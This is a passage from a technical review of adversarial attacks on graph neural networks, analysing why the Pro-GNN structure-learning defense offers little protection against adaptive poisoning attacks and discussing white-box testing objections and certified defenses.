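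Pro-GNN's successors have mostly still been tested against transfer attacks. *GSLB* (2023), a benchmark for graph structure learning, used Metattack to change up to 20% of the edges and found most graph structure learning methods strongly robust, more so than specialized defenses such as GCN-Jaccard. STABLE was among the best. These results do not contradict Mujkanovic and colleagues, because the benchmark's attacks did not take the graph learning into account.

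*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* defends a similar choice by arguing that in practice neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method. That is a reasonable description of many situations, but an attacker not knowing the defense protects the defender less than it seems to. Pro-GNN's code is public, and on Cora-ML the poisoned graphs made for Pro-GNN damaged all seven other models. An attacker who knows the data could compute such a graph without knowing which of those models the defender uses.

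## Why the assumptions stop protecting against an informed attacker

Pro-GNN's assumptions describe real graphs fairly well, and they helped against Metattack. But the defense did no better than an undefended GCN once attackers optimized against its whole training procedure. There are three likely causes, which can operate together: harmful changes need not leave the traces that the penalties target, an attacker can choose edges that increase those penalties only slightly, and Pro-GNN learns from the poisoned graph itself. Much of the evidence comes from tests of other defenses, so some of it applies to Pro-GNN only indirectly.

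### Harm without the usual traces

Jin and colleagues reasoned that attackers tend to link different communities because this is an efficient way to mislead a GCN, and Metattack left the traces they expected. But a defense can rely on these traces only if every harmful change leaves them. The survey by Jin and colleagues recommends using the characteristics of attacks to guide graph learning in defenses, and gives Pro-GNN as the example.

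Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for the low-rank trace in their own attacks by comparing the graph's singular values before and after they changed 7.5% of its edges to attack either the GCN or GCN-SVD. The attacks on GCN-SVD changed the largest singular values more, and the small ones less, than the attacks on the GCN did. This is expected when an attacker has to get past a low-rank filter. More surprisingly, effective attacks on the GCN, which has no such filter, can also lie among the largest singular values. This led the researchers to question the strategy of damping the small ones.

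Their attack on GCN-SVD shows how a false edge can become part of a strong pattern. GCN-SVD keeps the $r$ strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix. If $v_k(i)$ is node $i$'s entry in the $k$-th of these, the share of a new edge between $i$ and $j$ that survives is roughly

$$W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),\qquad P_{ii}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_k(i)^2$$

Suppose a graph consists of separate stars, each with a hub linked to 20 outer nodes that have no other links. Each star produces two equally strong patterns. If GCN-SVD keeps both, $P_{ii}$ is 1 for the hub and 1/20 for each outer node. By this estimate, a false edge between two hubs keeps all its weight, while one between outer nodes of different stars keeps 5%. This explains why the attacks on GCN-SVD favoured well-connected nodes.

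Pro-GNN subtracts the same amount from every singular value instead of discarding the small ones. Subtracting 0.5 erases a pattern of strength 0.4 but weakens a pattern of strength 10 by only 5%, so a change within a strong pattern should mostly survive in Pro-GNN too. This is an inference, because the published spectra cover only the GCN and GCN-SVD. In addition, the strongest attacks on Pro-GNN used nodes with about two links rather than hubs.

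Even if changes to the largest singular values are easier to notice, as some earlier work supposed, Mujkanovic and colleagues say it is unclear how a defender could exploit this without a clean copy of the graph or knowledge of its normal spectrum. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* is one of the newer defenses that still assume attacks mainly affect the small singular values and leave the large ones alone.

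### Edges that cost little under the penalties

When a defense adds a penalty to its training loss, an attacker can add the same penalty to the attack loss, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out. Against Pro-GNN, that could mean maximizing

$$\ell_{\text{attack}}-\mu_1\|A\|_*-\mu_2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)$$

where the attacker computes $\hat L$ from the attacked graph $A$ and chooses the weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The search then gives up some damage per flip in return for edges that the defense is likely to keep.

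The formula for a single edge, $s=1-\alpha/2-\lambda c/4$, shows what such edges look like. The database paper $v$ has features (0.6, 0.4), and the attacker's original choice $w$ was a typical machine-learning paper with features (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the attacker instead links $v$ to a borderline machine-learning paper $w'$ with features (0.45, 0.55). If both have two links after the attack, $c$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. With $\alpha=0.002$ as before, the edges settle at these weights:

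| $\lambda$ | Genuine edge $v$–$u$ | False edge $v$–$w$ | False edge $v$–$w'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

The new false edge keeps more weight than the genuine one at every setting. Raising $\lambda$ makes the problem worse, and at $\lambda = 60$ only the false edge is left.

An edge like this also does less damage. In the simplified GCN that averages once, linking $v$ to $w'$ gives $v$ an average of (0.64, 0.44), so $v$ is still classified as a database paper. A real GCN averages twice, so $w'$ also passes on the features of its own neighbours, which may be typical machine-learning papers. The edge penalty compares only the features of $v$ and $w'$. An attacker can therefore look for nodes that resemble the target but have very different neighbours, though the attack may then need more flips or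 a longer search.

Edges between classes are common in clean graphs too. In the Cora-ML graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, 80.4% of the 5,069 edges join papers of the same class. The other 990 or so join different classes, about four times as many as an attacker could add with a 5% budget.

The low-rank penalty can also miss attacks, as the six-node example illustrates. Instead of adding one edge between the two triangles, the attacker could move node 3 entirely into the other group. This takes five flips, two to delete its links to nodes 1 and 2 and three to add links to nodes 4, 5 and 6.

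| Six-node graph | Edges | Rank, with self-loops | Nuclear norm, with self-loops | Rank, without | Nuclear norm, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| One edge between them | 7 | 4 | 7.46 | 6 | 8.29 |
| Node 3 moved to the other group | 7 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

After the move, the graph again has two groups in which every node is linked to every other node. With self-loops, the two nonzero singular values change from 3 and 3 to 4 and 2, but their number (the rank) and their sum (the nuclear norm) stay the same. Neither measure distinguishes this graph from the clean one, because both measure how orderly the communities are, not whether each node is in the right one.

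The example shows a limit of the penalty, but the attack would need five flips on a node with two links. That is a budget of 250%, more than the 200% that Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed in their local tests. Feature smoothness might also expose the move. If nodes 1 to 3 have features (1, 0) and nodes 4 to 6 have (0, 1), the normalized smoothness penalty rises from 0 to 2. If node 3 had (0, 1) all along, the same move would lower the smoothness penalty from 2 to 0, and the poisoned graph would fit the smoothness assumption better than the clean one.

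Attackers chose less conspicuous edges against some defenses. GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between papers with no words in common, so the attacks on it joined papers that shared at least one. This barely restricted the attacks, because their edges joined different classes as often as those in attacks on the GCN. Attacks on GNNGuard favoured nodes with similar features. These attacks, and those on GCN-SVD and Soft-Median-GDC, joined nodes of the same class more often than attacks on the GCN did. Mujkanovic and colleagues take this as a sign that these three defenses filter out some links between classes and force the attacker to adapt.

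However, the strongest attacks on the remaining defenses, including Pro-GNN, linked nodes at least as dissimilar as those linked in attacks on the GCN. An attacker could avoid Pro-GNN's smoothness penalty by linking similar nodes, but apparently did not need to. Either the penalty was too weak at the tuned settings to remove dissimilar edges, or enough of them survived for other reasons.

### Learning from the poisoned graph

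Pro-GNN starts with $S=A$, the graph that the attacker has already changed, and its closeness term then penalizes any move away from that graph. The clean graph $A_0$ is itself such a move. If the attacker flipped $\Delta$ edges, returning to the clean graph costs

$$\|A-A_0\|_F^2=2\Delta$$

Undoing a 5% attack on Cora, which makes 253 flips, adds a penalty of 506. Pro-GNN's objective is therefore lower for the clean graph than for the received one only if the other terms together fall by more than 506. The sparsity penalty would fall by only about 32, even at the largest $\alpha$ that Jin and colleagues tried and if every flip had added an edge. The rest of the reduction would have to come from the nuclear norm, the feature differences and the classifier's loss.

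In the six-node graph without self-loops, removing the single false edge lowers the nuclear norm by 0.29 but adds 2 to the closeness term. The weight $\beta$ would have to exceed about 6.9 for the reduction to outweigh the increase, and the largest value in the experiments on Cora was 5. A smaller $\beta$ still weakens the edge, which may be enough to correct a prediction, but does not remove it.

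A defender could let the learned graph differ more from the received one by lowering the weight on the closeness term. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the DeepRobust code gives this term its own weight, which the published objective lacks. But the term also protects genuine edges that look unusual, and lowering its weight exposes them to the same penalties as false edges.

The classifier depends on the poisoned graph as well. Its first training steps use an $S$ that is still almost identical to $A$, and its loss then helps decide which edges to keep. Ai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, offer indirect evidence that this matters. They split the information that features $X$ and edges $A$ carry about the labels $Y$ into two parts:

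$$I(X,A;Y)=I(X;Y)+I(A;Y\mid X)$$

The information in a graph can be split into what the features reveal alone and what the edges add. An attack on edges can reduce only the second part. So when a GNN does worse than a network that ignores the edges, the features still contain their information, but the GNN has learned to use it badly. Ai and colleagues trace the damage to training on the modified edges paired with the original features. Their two remedies change the order of training without cleaning the graph. One trains on the features first and adds the edges afterwards, and the other introduces the edges progressively. With 20% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, these raised the GCN's accuracy by 15.2% and 16.9%.

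Changing only the order of training produces these large gains, which suggests that seeing false edges early causes much of the damage. Pro-GNN's classifier sees them from the start. But the test is a transfer attack, because Metattack's surrogate is trained in the ordinary way. An attacker who knew about the new order might choose different edges.

The transfer results for Pro-GNN also fit this explanation. A graph poisoned to attack the GCN hurt Pro-GNN nearly as much as one poisoned to attack Pro-GNN itself, as we would expect if the defense ended up training a GCN on a lightly edited copy of the poisoned graph. But penalties that were too weak could produce the same result. Distinguishing the two explanations would require attacking a version of Pro-GNN that starts from a different graph or trains its classifier on features first.

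In the evasion results, Pro-GNN trained on a clean graph and still only matched the GCN, so learning from poisoned data cannot explain those results either. A simpler explanation may be that the learned matrix $S$ holds weights for one particular graph, so it gives no guidance about an edge that appears after training unless the defender repeats the learning.

### Objections to the white-box tests

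Real attackers rarely have the white-box knowledge used in these tests. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept this, but argue that a model that withstands the strongest attacks is less likely to have weaknesses that a real adversary could find. Testing this way could also help users avoid an arms race in which each new attack requires another repair.

The attacker in these tests knew Pro-GNN's code, which is public, and the true classes of all the test nodes, which no real attacker would know. The tests therefore do not show how much damage an attacker could do with the code alone. Still, Pro-GNN would have little advantage even against an attacker who did not know about the defense, since its advantage was small even on the Cora-ML graph poisoned for the GCN.

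Another objection is that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, so equal scores for Pro-GNN and the GCN do not prove that the two are equally robust. That is correct, but the uncertainty probably works against Pro-GNN. Many researchers have spent years refining attacks on the GCN, and Mujkanovic and colleagues expect its estimate to be closer to the truth than the estimates for the defenses, each of which has faced far less scrutiny. A better attack is therefore more likely to lower Pro-GNN's score than the GCN's. (The GCN's estimate was not exact either, since the poisoned graph made for Pro-GNN hurt it more than its own did.)

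Better settings might also make Pro-GNN more robust. The researchers tuned each model on a single random split and say they could not search every combination. Pro-GNN has so many settings that they could easily have missed a good combination. But tuning helps the undefended model too. The tuned GCN, with 64 hidden units instead of 16 and no dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), was substantially more robust than the default version. Anyone who reports better settings for Pro-GNN would have to attack it again with those settings, because different edges may then damage it.

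The deepest objection is that changing a node's links may change its correct class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm et al., 2023) notes that manual inspection works for slightly altered images but is difficult for graphs. If a node has only one link, removing that link leaves it with no neighbours. Extra conditions such as a fixed degree distribution do not solve the problem, because an attacker can rewire an entire graph by repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges without changing any node's degree.

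One proposal compares the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$ that represents the correct answer given the graph. The two must agree on the clean graph. A change is adversarial only if $f$ switches class while $g$ does not. If $g$ switches and $f$ does not, $f$ is over-robust. A model that labels every paper a database paper is perfectly robust by the usual measure, but it is over-robust wherever a change to the graph changes the correct answer.

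To have a known $g$, they generated graphs with two classes, fixed link probabilities within and between classes, and features drawn from a normal distribution around each class's mean. The best possible classifier for such graphs can be calculated. For most nodes, the usual attack budgets allowed many altered graphs in which another class had become more likely, and every GNN they tested was over-robust. They saw similar patterns on real graphs. A considerable part of what researchers normally count as robustness was over-robustness.

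By this standard, moving node 3 into the other group may not be an attack. A reference classifier that relied mainly on links would assign it to its new group. In a citation graph, though, a false citation doesn't change what a paper is about. Node 3's original label is still correct, but the defender, who sees only the altered graph, may no longer have enough evidence to recover it. The objection therefore limits what we can expect of a defense when the attacker has a large budget.

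Gosch and colleagues' argument does little to support Pro-GNN. At a global budget of 2.5%, an attacker has about 127 flips on Cora-ML, which change the links of at most 254 of the 2,485 nodes and leave those of about nine in ten nodes unchanged. Gosch and colleagues studied only evasion attacks on newly added nodes, and they give no reason why Pro-GNN should compare better with the GCN once researchers exclude changes that alter a node's class.

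### Certified guarantees

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness by proving that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide a graph's edges into separate groups, train a GNN on each and let the GNNs vote. An edge's group depends only on the features of its two nodes, so adding or deleting one edge affects one group and changes at most one vote. If 500 of 800 GNNs choose the correct class and 200 choose the runner-up, the prediction withstands any 149 edge additions or deletions. With so many groups, each has almost no edges, so the method adds predicted links between nodes that probably share a class. Its accuracy therefore depends on homophily, as Pro-GNN's does, but the guarantee holds even if that assumption fails.

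The results on Cora-ML and Pubmed exceeded the accuracy of a structure-blind network, while an earlier certificate for poisoned edges fell below that baseline on every graph compared. In tests on synthetic graphs, the method helped only when at least 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and predicting links is too computationally demanding for ogbn-arxiv. No one knows how much more robust the vote is than the certificate guarantees, because no adaptive attack on such ensembles exists yet.

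### The missing experiment

No published test shows which of Pro-GNN's assumptions, if any, still help against an adaptive attacker. Jin and colleagues compared the components on graphs that Metattack had already poisoned, so every version was tested on the same edges. An adaptive version of that test would remove the low-rank, sparsity and smoothness penalties one at a time, tune each reduced defense, and compute a new attack against it. If removing a penalty changed which edges the attacker chose but not the final accuracy, the attacker had been working around that penalty. If accuracy fell, the penalty had been protecting the model. The same experiment could vary the closeness weight and the starting graph to test how much the defense's dependence on the poisoned graph matters.

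Mujkanovic and colleagues left the nuclear norm out of their auxiliary models without weakening the attack, which suggests that it adds little protection against an informed attacker. One of their general lessons is that an attacker can safely leave out of these models any components that complicate the search but barely help the defense.
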